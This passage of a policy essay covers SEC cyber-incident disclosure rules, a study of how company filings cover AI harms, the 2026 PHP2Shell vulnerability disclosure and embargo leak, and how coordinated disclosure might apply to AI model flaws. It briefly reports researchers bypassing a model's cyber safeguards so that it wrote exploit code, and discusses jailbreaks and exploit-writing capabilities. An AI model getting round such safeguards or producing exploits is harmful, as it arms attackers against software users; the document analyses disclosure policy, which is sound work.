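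Five American trade associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to abolish Item 1.05: SIFMA, which represents securities firms and asset managers, and four banking groups. They repeated the request in April 2026, during a review of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of rules on what filings must contain. SEC chair Atkins had announced the review and invited comments in *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*. Financial Executives International's *CCR Responds to the Securities and Exchange Commission’s Request for Comments* also recommends repeal.

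The associations mainly object that companies may have to publish while an attack is still under way. They count at least ten federal rules that require financial institutions to report cyber incidents confidentially. Those reports give agencies time to assess the threat and warn other potential victims. They argue that a public filing cuts that time short and alerts both the attackers and other criminals who might exploit the same weakness. They say some attackers have threatened to report their victims to the SEC unless the victims pay.

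The associations also have practical objections. A company that wants a delay must explain its case to federal agencies during the most confused days of an attack, which is hardest for small companies, and a government shutdown can slow the agencies. Early filings may also contain mistakes, and shareholders can sue over them. The associations would prefer companies to use the form's Item 8.01, which covers other events that a company thinks investors should know about and has no fixed deadline.

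SIFMA and its partners say companies are already moving that way. Since May 2024, they have made about 50 cyber-related filings under Item 8.01, while filings under Item 1.05 more than halved in 2025. The associations conclude that Item 1.05 is unnecessary. But in May 2024 a senior SEC official reminded companies to use Item 1.05 only for material incidents, because some had been using it for minor ones. Filings would have fallen after that reminder even if the rule were working well.

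The associations also say that Regulation FD would still ensure that companies share material news with everyone. But it would require this only after a company had told a favoured investor, so a company that told nobody would comply.

Consumer Reports (2025) and three other advocacy groups opposed the original petition, calling the associations' allegations "overblown". The groups argued that in its first 18 months the rule had given investors relevant information and helped public and private organisations track cyberattacks.

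The associations are probably right that the mere existence of a filing can warn an attacker, even if the filing omits technical details. The Justice Department accepts that risk as a reason for delay only when the company is repairing critical infrastructure or a critical system. The associations' argument for confidential reporting is strongest for banks, whose supervisors already receive such reports and can act on them. An AI developer may have no comparable supervisor, in which case repeal would remove its deadline for public disclosure and leave it with no deadline for confidential reporting.

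Item 1.05 appears to still be in force as of early December 2026, and the SEC does not seem to have proposed repealing it since the associations' letter. The SEC proposed a major change to its disclosure rules in November, but it concerned executive and director pay, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026).

### How much AI harm do filings cover?

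Item 1.05, Regulation FD and Article 17 all depend on what matters to investors. Some defend this approach by arguing that it indirectly protects other people too, because harm to them eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost sales. Critics want companies to disclose harm to others even if it never costs the company money. A rule that requires companies to disclose both what matters to investors and how they harm others uses *double materiality*.

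Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested how far company filings cover AI harm. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from January 2016 to September 2026 from three public databases, and 18,229 SEC filings by 328 companies. They used language models to sort the incidents, and the warnings in the filings, into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination and security vulnerabilities. On samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings, a human coder agreed closely with the main model. For each incident, they checked whether a company involved had disclosed that type of risk beforehand, and whether it afterwards disclosed the risk in its next regular filing or reported the incident itself.

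Three-quarters of the incidents, 6,771, involved no SEC-registered company that had provided or used the AI system. Some involved private companies, and for others, including many cases of deliberate misuse, the records listed no company. Another 329 incidents lacked a suitable filing before or after the event, which left 1,901 to compare.

| Did the company disclose the type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
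|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only beforehand | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

At most half of the 1,901 incidents were therefore covered. The researchers treat this as an upper bound because a general sentence about a company's AI was often enough to count as disclosure. Companies reported only 33 of the incidents themselves in their filings. Where a company had already warned of the risk, it usually left the warning unchanged after the incident or revised it only in general terms.

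Coverage depended heavily on the type of harm. Filings disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of *system failures*, in which AI made errors, broke down or had a security weakness, but for only 2% of *social system harms*, such as disinformation, damage to the news media and concentration of power. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of harm that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already disclosed as a risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and Alphabet's filings mentioned no such risk before or after the incident.

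The same gap appeared within individual companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, so it doesn't only reflect which companies had which incidents. The researchers think cost is the most likely explanation. Someone who suffers discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain or seek compensation, which makes the harm a financial risk to the company. Damage to public debate rarely gives an individual a claim. But the researchers could see what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them, so some companies may have left out risks that were financially important.

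Disclosure has improved considerably. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For discrimination and toxic content that harmed groups or society in non-economic ways, the share fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since then. For social system harms, it barely changed, from 99% to 96%.

A company's size may matter as well. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that one incident may be too small to affect an investor's view of such a large company. If so, the same injury could be material at a small AI company but not at a very large one.

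The databases rely on media coverage, so people could usually learn about these incidents without reading a filing. Filings matter more for information that only the developer has, such as a test result or a near miss. The study can't show how often companies leave such information out of their filings.

### A proposed form for AI incidents

The SEC could ask companies to disclose AI incidents specifically. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Social Science Research Council, examined 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. Most concerned business deals or financial results, and few mentioned safety. A language model judged two-thirds of the filings it could classify to be positive in tone. This is a crude measure, because a company with no incidents would look the same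 as one that had concealed them. But it is consistent with the later finding that companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in the matched sample.

The brief proposes that the SEC first issue guidance on what counts as a material AI incident. Examples would include systematic model failures, major outages, errors that require a company to compensate or assist many customers, and the loss of an outside model that a product depends on. Companies would watch for warning signs, such as changes in the rate of harmful outputs or successful jailbreaks, and consider whether they were material. The SEC would then add an AI incident entry to Form 8-K, modelled on Item 1.05, and require each company to report annually on how it manages AI.

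These duties would apply only to companies that report to the SEC. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did when the proposal was written, so Strauss and colleagues also called for undoing parts of a 2012 law that made it easier for large companies to stay private. Anthropic has since registered its shares. The rest of the proposal is unlikely to be adopted for now, because in December 2025 Atkins declined to require specific disclosures about AI risks, saying existing rules already cover material information.

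Even if the SEC adopted the proposal, it would give little early warning. A company would have to file when an AI failure meaningfully affected its operations, customers, compliance or finances, but not merely because a model had gained a dangerous ability. Strauss and colleagues see this as an advantage because investors and courts understand business losses better than abstract capabilities. But Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits was a technical success that disrupted nothing at Anthropic. A listed company with a similar result might have nothing to file until somebody misused the model and the misuse affected the company's own business.

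Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that public authorities fine companies for harming others, so that investors would care about the harm and companies would have to disclose it. Fines could lead companies to report some harms they now leave out of filings, but an authority has to learn about a harm before it can punish anyone, so it needs another source of information. Above all, a test based on what matters to investors leaves out serious harm to people who cannot make the company pay. A disclosure rule meant to protect them would have to depend on how badly they could be hurt, whatever the cost to the company.

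## How does computer security decide when a flaw becomes public?

Coordinated disclosure, the usual practice in computer security, applies whether or not a flaw matters to investors, so it also covers free programs that have no investors. How long a flaw stays private depends mainly on how hard it is to fix and whether attackers already know about it.

### From secrecy to deadlines

In 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled a sizeable part of the early internet. The US government responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC passed reports of flaws to software makers, or *vendors*, and said nothing in public until the vendor had a fix. Many researchers believed that vendors used this silence to put off repairs, and from 1993 some of them posted their findings directly to Bugtraq, a public mailing list. This practice, *full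 disclosure*, shamed vendors into acting but gave attackers the details at the same time. Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, criticized full disclosure in his essay *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001).

CERT/CC had by then chosen a middle course. In 2000 it began giving vendors 45 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, whether or not a fix was ready. Google's researchers took longer to adopt deadlines. They left the timing to vendors for more than a decade, according to the disclosure policy of Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding flaws in widely used software. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, so Project Zero sets deadlines. Its policy uses "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" only for the older arrangement, in which the vendor decides the timing, but much of the field also uses the term for private reporting with a deadline.

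### One flaw, from report to publication

PHP is a free programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at Calif, a security firm auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported that a stranger could run code on a web server by sending it a specially built request. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that the flaw involved PHP's limit on how much memory each request may use. A request that reached the limit at a particular moment could leave half-finished data behind, and PHP might later treat that data as complete. An attacker who could control when a request reached the limit could exploit this mistake.

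Calif then asked for an urgent meeting and showed a small working exploit, which the PHP security team confirmed was real, according to *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026). The private advisory, a draft of the eventual public notice, dates from 27 August.

The repair took longer. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, dates the proposed fix to 25 September and the final version to 18 October. When an operation crosses the memory limit, PHP now lets it finish cleanly and then stops the request. The developers had to change 390 files because so much of PHP's code allocates memory.

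A finished fix still had to reach people's servers. The PHP project publishes source code, but most people install a version packaged by someone else, such as the makers of the Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat operating systems. These distributors received the fix under embargo so they could have their packages ready. Cloudflare and other companies that filter web traffic prepared rules to block attacks on sites that had not yet updated.

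PHP released the fix on 21 October, together with a second, related one. The advisories listed the affected versions and some temporary protections, and rated the memory flaw 9.2 out of 10 for severity. Daubois explained the mechanism the same day, with extracts from the old and new code. In an open-source project, the details can hardly stay private for long after the fix, because anyone can compare the two versions and work out what was wrong. Project Zero usually considers a public source-code fix equivalent to disclosure.

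### Different clocks

The process took 71 days from report to release. Under CERT/CC's usual limit, the details would have become public on 25 September, the day the developers proposed their fix. Project Zero's limit would have given them until 9 November.

| Whose clock | Usual limit | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days after the report | Publication, whether or not a fix exists |
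| Project Zero | 90 days after the report | Publication if there is no fix; otherwise 30 days after the fix |
| Project Zero, for flaws under attack | 7 days after the report | Publication |
| Open-source distributors' private lists | 14 days | Publication |

Dahlman (2026), in a discussion among open-source maintainers, gives 14 days as the longest embargo the distributors' lists accept. This limit is shorter partly because it covers a later stage, when companies such as Red Hat are preparing packages and the program's maintainers often already have a fix.

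Project Zero's extra 30 days give users time to install a fix before the team publishes details of the flaw. If a vendor fixes the flaw on day 60, the team publishes the details on day 90, and if the fix comes on day 90, it publishes them on day 120. A vendor that misses the 90-day deadline but commits to a fix within another 14 days may get an extension, but the limit is still day 120, so users have less time to update. A fix on day 104, for example, leaves them 16 days.

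Google has extended the limits further in only 10 of 2,103 cases. One was for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which took 216 days. When attackers are already using a flaw, the limit is only seven days, because secrecy cannot keep the flaw from them.

In July 2025, Google's Project Zero started a trial that adds an announcement at the start of the disclosure process. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes who received the report, which product the flaw affects, when it reported the flaw and when the 90 days run out. It doesn't describe the flaw. These announcements appear in *Reporting Transparency*, a public table that the team was still updating in November 2026. One entry shows that Apple received a report about "macOS Frameworks" on 30 October and has until 28 January 2027.

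Willis (2025), who announced the trial for Project Zero, wanted to shorten what he calls the "upstream patch gap". For example, a chip company may repair its driver, the software that lets a phone use the chip, long before phone makers pass the repair on to their customers. An early announcement prompts phone makers to ask about the repair and lets outsiders measure how long it takes to reach people's devices. The entry marks an omission, as brackets do in a redacted contract, but it also has an end date, which most contract redactions since 2019 do not.

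Willis concedes that the announcements may bring unwelcome attention to vendors that supply their products directly to users, since nobody else can act on the warning. He argues that such vendors now account for a minority of the team's reports. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier said he had "mixed feelings" about the change. Some unease is reasonable, because Google competes with several of the companies it names, and customers can't tell from an entry whether a flaw is serious or minor.

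### What can end an embargo

A deadline is only one release trigger. There are four others, and people sometimes disagree about whether they have occurred.

- **A fix.** The vendor normally announces the flaw when the repair becomes available. The finder may keep the technical details back for longer, as Project Zero does.
- **An attack.** Evidence that criminals are using the flaw shortens the embargo or ends it, because potential victims need to know.
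- **A leak.** If the details get out, the vendor has to weigh the harm of official silence against that of publishing before the fix is ready.
- **Independent discovery.** A second finder shows that others can find the flaw too. That finder may join the embargo, but has no obligation to, having learned nothing in confidence.
- **A deadline.** The finder publishes even if there is no fix.

Project Zero also makes a report public if the vendor says it will not fix the problem, and it adds a technical assessment of the vendor's response. The team reasons that a problem the vendor does not consider worth fixing does not need to be kept secret. It says vendors now assess its reports more carefully.

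Project Zero tries to prevent leaks by telling few people. It normally refuses to share reports with other organisations that use the affected product, even though they are at risk. In its experience, sharing under embargo leads to more leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. It also tries to deny Google's other teams early access. PHP could not have been so strict, since its fix was of little use until distributors had packaged it.

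### Do deadlines speed up fixes?

Between February 2015, when it began allowing extensions, and July 2025, Project Zero recorded 1,927 new or fixed flaws. Vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the 14-day extension. The remaining 60, about 3%, became public without a fix. One vendor became 40% faster at responding to reports about the same product over seven years, and another doubled how often it issued security updates.

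These figures suggest that vendors take the deadline seriously, but the figures come from the team that set it. There is also no comparison group, so some vendors might have become faster anyway. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors moved its reports ahead of those with no deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying other repairs.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) makes a more careful comparison. It uses records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to compare how quickly vendors repaired flaws before and after the flaws became public. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet released a fix was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one if the flaw was public. Vendors also fixed severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were faster than companies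 selling closed software. The study mainly supports backing a deadline with the threat of publication, but it doesn't show which deadline is best.

PHP's own history shows how long a repair can take without outside pressure. A developer found the first signs of the memory flaw in 2024, while fixing something from a security audit. The team considered several repairs, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking add-ons written by other people. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a repair, and work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". After Calif's report, the fix took ten weeks. Besides setting a deadline, the report proved that attackers could use the flaw, which nobody had managed to show in 2024. The Foundation also had the money to put several people on the problem full time.

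### Does publication spread attacks?

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Mitra and Ransbotham used attack alerts from clients of an American security company to compare flaws that finders had published in full with those disclosed in a more limited way. An early version from 2011 covered 960 clients. Full disclosure made the first attack come sooner, spread attacks faster between targets, and increased the share of targets that attackers reached. It did not change the total number of attacks.

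The effect was stronger when people were reporting many flaws at once. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may take advantage of busy periods, when defenders' attention is divided. If so, the thousands of flaws that AI models are now finding would make careless publication more harmful than it was when the researchers collected their data.

Releasing a fix can also provoke attacks, because it reveals the flaw to everyone but protects only those who install it. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang used decoy servers to measure attacks. Attacks on a previously secret flaw jumped when the vendor released a fix, then gradually declined. If the flaw was already public, a fix reduced attacks.

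Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws makes little difference to attackers. Its reports usually describe one step of an attack that needs several, and developing the rest takes skill and money. The team argues that anyone who has both could find another flaw without its help. This argument was reasonable when few people could write exploits, but it is weaker now that models such as Mythos Preview can write them, because attackers no longer need the skill themselves.

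### Telling the authorities first

Until recently, a vendor could usually go through this process without telling any government. That changed in the EU on 11 September 2026, when the reporting duty in Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act took effect. The Act sets security rules for products that contain software or connect to a network. A manufacturer that learns of an *actively exploited* flaw in its product must now report it, through one shared platform, to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

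The manufacturer submits the report in three parts: an early warning within 24 hours, general information about the flaw and the attack within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other protection becoming available. Under the Act, it must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, what they can do about it, although the authorities will often hear first.

More than 50 security experts objected to a draft of this duty in an open letter in October 2023. They warned that it would give dozens of government bodies access to a running list of unfixed flaws, and that the list would be a tempting target for spies and criminals. They also feared that governments might use the flaws for surveillance, and that researchers would hesitate to report flaws to vendors who had to pass them on so quickly. They wanted the reporting period to begin only once an effective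 protection was publicly available.

The final law partly addresses this objection. It covers only flaws for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used them, so at least one attacker already knows about each flaw reported. It would not have covered the PHP memory flaw in August, because there was no sign that anyone was attacking it. The early reports can be quite general, and the fuller description is due after the fix. A national team can also delay sharing a report with its counterparts in other countries on security grounds. But other attackers may not know about the flaw, and even a general description might now be enough for someone with a capable AI model to find it.

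### The maintainers' debate over AI

In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley (2026), who coordinates security reports for large open-source projects, asked other maintainers on the public mailing list oss-security whether embargoes still made sense. His projects were getting so many reports from people using AI that he was tempted to assume others could easily find the same flaws, and to stop treating them as secret.

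He had practical reasons too. His projects allow embargoes of up to 90 days, but handling so many reports in private led to accidents that ended embargoes before distributors were warned. Overworked developers were also pasting secret reports into public AI services, whose operators might use the text to train later models. If the reports were public from the start, far more people could help with the repairs.

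Some of Stanley's colleagues preferred the existing system. They pointed out that some business licences forbid the AI company from learning from what customers type. Where the company can use the text, it takes around six months to reach a new model, and the embargo is over by then. They also argued that AI searches are slow and expensive, so the claim that someone else could use AI to find a flaw may only mean that anyone can find anything with enough time and money.

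Dahlman thought that the cost of finding a flaw should affect when it becomes public. Anyone could probably find a flaw that a small model finds on a desktop computer, but they might not be able to find one that took Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. He also argued that AI was helping people find flaws faster than it was helping them fix them, so publishing reports immediately would interrupt maintainers more often without getting the repairs done.

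ROI AI (2026), a poster who had sent about a dozen reports to one major project, called immediate publication "absurd" because it would help attackers and put maintainers under more time pressure. The poster doubted that duplicate reports were common, since none of those dozen or so had yet been rejected as a duplicate. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle replied to Stanley that the maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several widely used internet address servers seemed to agree with him. Stanley decided only to keep reminding colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes and to take care with public AI services, which was less than he had first considered.

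The PHP flaw supports Stanley's point about duplicates. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem on the same day as Calif, and the security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it 13 days later. In October a fourth company, Chainguard, found the problem in one night using a frontier model and a basic prompt, though its search was easier because one of the original researchers had told it that something was coming in PHP. But not every AI search succeeded. The PHP Foundation had scanned PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year and apparently didn't realise the danger, since it dates its alarm to August.

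Immediate publication would still have been a bad choice for PHP. The developers needed six weeks to propose a fix and almost four more to finish it. During that time, most of the world's websites would have been open to attack by anyone who read the report. Duplicate discoveries are a reason to shorten embargoes and put more people on repairs, but they don't speed up the repairs by themselves.

Chainguard's quick success also raises doubts about Project Zero's early announcements. Willis calls them "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", and the team states in its policy that merely naming an affected product gives attackers nothing useful. Chainguard needed little more than the product's name. This is only one case, and the hint came from someone who knew that the flaw was serious, which an entry in Project Zero's table would not reveal. But naming a narrow component has become riskier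 now that a model can search all of its code overnight.

### From publication to attack

Attackers had been getting faster before these models existed. In *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, measured the average time between a fix and the first known attack. It fell from 63 days for 2018 and 2019 to 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and to five days for 2023. These averages leave out flaws that attackers used before a fix existed, which made up 97 of the 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023.

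OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the first requests aimed at the second PHP flaw reached the security company's decoy servers, which exist only to attract and record attacks, 2 hours and 21 minutes after the fix was released. Some details had leaked the day before, so this isn't a clean measure of how long it takes to turn a fix into an attack. The decoys also could not show whether the requests would have worked on a real server. But a site owner who waited until the next morning to update would already have been exposed to attempts.

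Project Zero gives users 30 days to update before it publishes the details of a fixed flaw. This delay withholds a convenient explanation from most people, but it was never meant to keep the flaw secret from skilled attackers, who have long studied fixes. If a model can produce that explanation from the fix, the delay protects fewer people.

### How the PHP embargo broke

The PHP team had planned its release for 22 October. Close to 100 vendors were working towards it, according to *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026). The two flaws stayed secret until 20 October, then became public in several ways within a day. People then called the pair *PHP2Shell*.

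| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers begin to circulate online |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its exploit working |
| 20 October, 21:57 | OffSeq's decoys receive their first request that looks like an attack |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix, a day early |

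The information seems to have leaked without anyone stealing it. An anonymous forum post started some of the rumours, and its writer later claimed not to have known about the embargo (Tom's Hardware, *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*). The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real, while acknowledging that everyone was supposed to wait. Calif deleted its video, but copies kept spreading. The embargo could hold only if none of the many organisations involved made a mistake or changed its mind.

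The rumours helped attackers more than defenders. The flaws were as serious as rumoured, and anyone who wanted to attack PHP now knew there was something to find. But Daubois found that the most widely repeated advice, to turn off a setting for tracking uploads, applied only to the second flaw. None of the accounts he read mentioned the protection that the official advisory listed first for the memory flaw. A site owner who followed the popular advice could still have been open to the worse attack.

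Even after the first leak, PHP waited almost a day to release its fix. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) explains that distributors were still packaging the fix, so an immediate release would have left many users without an easy way to install it. A leak may therefore justify a faster release, but not necessarily an immediate one.

Chainguard, which supplies ready-made packages of open-source software, decided not to wait. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that his company had found and exploited the flaw with little effort, that much of the news was already public, and that other security vendors had confirmed attacks. He said the disclosure guidelines allow early release once there is evidence of attacks, and he made the fixed packages available to everyone. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that there had been no confirmed exploits, only people "probing,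 trying to exploit". The two also disagree about whether Chainguard warned the PHP team.

The available evidence mostly supports Adermann. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the release, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) also dates the first attempts to 17 October. These reports show that someone was trying to use the flaw before the leak, but not that anyone had succeeded. It might even have been a researcher testing a theory. Barnes argues that if probing were enough to end an embargo, no embargo would survive, because someone is always probing. The attempts would probably not have met the EU's test either, which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw.

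Lorenc's argument about the risk of rediscovery was stronger. But his early release gave his users the fix only about six hours sooner, and during that time attackers could study it while most PHP users could not install it. Attackers tried to exploit the second flaw on OffSeq's decoys within two and a half hours of the official release, so six hours was a meaningful head start for them.

The damage seems to have been smaller than many people feared. By 26 October one laboratory had counted more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 internet addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers that he had deliberately made easy to attack. There were no known public reports of a successful attack on a real organisation, though victims may not have noticed or reported one.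 Palo Alto Networks, a security company, withdrew its claim linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency. Trail of Bits, another security company, had reportedly built a much more reliable exploit but had not published it.

The search for flaws in PHP also continued after publication. In *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, Arghire (2026) reported another flaw on 23 November. If something interrupts PHP while it is overwriting its stored data about a visitor, an attacker who controls the new data may again be able to run code on the server.

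Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get the October fix. The PHP project officially supports only version 8.2 and later, although others helped adapt the fix for some older versions. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. A longer embargo would not have repaired the oldest systems, whose owners could protect themselves only after they learned of the danger.

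## Does that practice work for AI models' own flaws and dangerous capabilities?

Coordinated disclosure suited the PHP flaw because one project was responsible for it, the project's developers could write a complete fix, and site owners could install that fix. For flaws in AI models, at least one of these conditions is often missing. A dangerous capability is even less like a software flaw, because nothing in the model is broken.

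A case from June 2026 shows some of the difficulties. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model for general use with strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of them. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of the researchers' report and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched Fable 5 off for everyone. The model returned on 1 July with an extra filter, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

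### Where the comparison fails

A software flaw usually has one responsible vendor, but a jailbreak may affect several companies' models. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* calls such flaws "transferable." Computer security has some experience with shared flaws, since Spectre and Meltdown affected several chip makers. But the hundred or so companies involved in the PHP release were all waiting for the same fix, whereas AI developers each have to build and test their own protection. The first to finish may reveal the problem while the others are still exposed.

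The fix may be only partial. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks. Google has said that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, dispute this, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both views may be partly right, since a developer can quickly block a known technique while its model remains vulnerable to new ones. A rule to publish a jailbreak's details "after the fix" is therefore vague. A more useful rule might be to publish them once outsiders have tried the technique and close variations of it, and nearly always failed.

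People also have to agree that a flaw exists. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out that everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. A developer learns very little from one spam email that gets through a filter, but much more from an easy, repeatable way around it. A report may therefore need statistics as well as an example. Whether an output counts as a flaw also depends on what the developer built the model for. Violent text might be a serious fault in a finished chatbot but normal for a raw model that other companies are supposed to adapt. Developers often change hosted models without telling users, so a reporter may be unable to reproduce a fault that the developer has since fixed. Later training can also bring the fault back.

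Hosted models are easier to fix because users don't have to install anything. Anthropic's new classifier applied to every Fable 5 user at once, while perhaps half of the vulnerable PHP systems will never get their fix. When anyone can download a model, the developer cannot recall its *weights* (the numbers it learns in training and needs to run) from other people's computers. A disclosure deadline might push the developer to make its next model safer, but it can't repair the copies people already have. The most useful thing the developer can do about those copies is to warn the people they could be used against.

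The comparison is weakest for dangerous capabilities. Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits was not a mistake that Anthropic could correct. Anthropic could restrict the model, but the lasting remedy was for thousands of software maintainers to repair their own programs. If a model could help someone design a virus, part of the remedy might be for companies that make DNA to order to screen their orders more carefully. In both cases the developer learns of the danger first, but other people have to do most of the work of reducing it. That work has no obvious end date, so publication can't be timed to a single fix.

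### Does publication help defenders?

AI researchers were already arguing about this comparison in 2019. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, but held back its larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the delay "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security.

OpenAI's critics also borrowed arguments from computer security. Rowan Zellers, whose team at the University of Washington built a model called Grover to generate fake news, argued that attackers could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study one. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, said researchers needed access to such tools to guard against misuse. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, copied GPT-2 and published their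 version to show that holding it back was futile. Gokaslan also noted that software researchers often delayed publication by only about a month, far less than OpenAI had.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, replied that these arguments work for software because software is unusually easy to repair. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically. Many misuses of AI exploit the way people live and work, which is much harder to change. For example, criminals used AI-generated speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which no patch can fix. Warning people to trust voices less may also make them doubt genuine calls.

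A detector for AI-generated speech would help only if someone monitored private calls, paid for the computing, and dealt with false alarms. Attackers could also train their systems to evade the detector. Grover's developers found that once they had filtered out the articles their detector could catch, the rest were harder to detect.

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers and defenders would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether they can use it. For defenders, it also matters whether a good defence exists and how hard it is to spread. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

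They also answer the argument that somebody else would make the discovery. A hostile state might well do so, but many less capable attackers could not, and a publisher has to consider all of them. They reject the excuse that another researcher will soon publish the same thing, because if everyone used it, nobody would ever hold anything back. They want researchers to ask instead what rule the whole field should follow.

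Their case rests on examples and reasoning, with no measurements of actual misuse. It also leaves out other benefits of openness, such as holding AI companies to account, though they say a full decision must consider them. But their distinction between software and society has held up well. It suggests that a finding about hacking should reach software maintainers quickly, because they can act on it, while the details of a biological danger may help attackers more than anyone else. Capable models have probably also widened the Goldilocks zone, since a model can supply some of the skill an attacker lacks.

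The argument applies most clearly to code, weights and working methods, and much less to a general statement that a danger exists.

### Proposals for reporting

Since 2024, researchers have proposed several systems for getting AI risk information to the people who can use it. They address different weaknesses in the comparison with software and could be combined.

O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, deal with abilities that could cause serious harm but may also help defenders. They interviewed 66 experts and designed a process around a *clearinghouse*, an office that receives reports and passes them on:

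1. A finder, such as the developer, an outside evaluator or a government tester, reports evidence of the capability to the clearinghouse.
2. The clearinghouse, preferably a US government office, decides which reports are serious and sends each to the agency that leads on that kind of risk. For cyberattacks on infrastructure, this would be CISA.
3. The lead agency checks the evidence and brings in other defenders, which might include AI companies, cloud providers or DNA manufacturers.
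4. The defenders prepare before the capability becomes public.

This can work only if attackers don't know the capability exists or can't get a model that has it. Both conditions are temporary. Attackers could learn about the capability through espionage or a careless post, and they could get a model that has it if someone steals the weights or a rival catches up.

The interviews also showed why developers and researchers might not report. Companies feared that an agency would leak their trade secrets. Researchers risked breaking the law just by checking a result, for example if a model had worked out classified facts about nuclear weapons. No government office was clearly responsible for receiving voluntary reports. O'Brien and colleagues want legal protection for people who report to the clearinghouse and very strong security for its files, which would attract spies. Their main aim is to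 give defenders as much time as possible. That is sensible, but it provides no natural date for telling everyone else.

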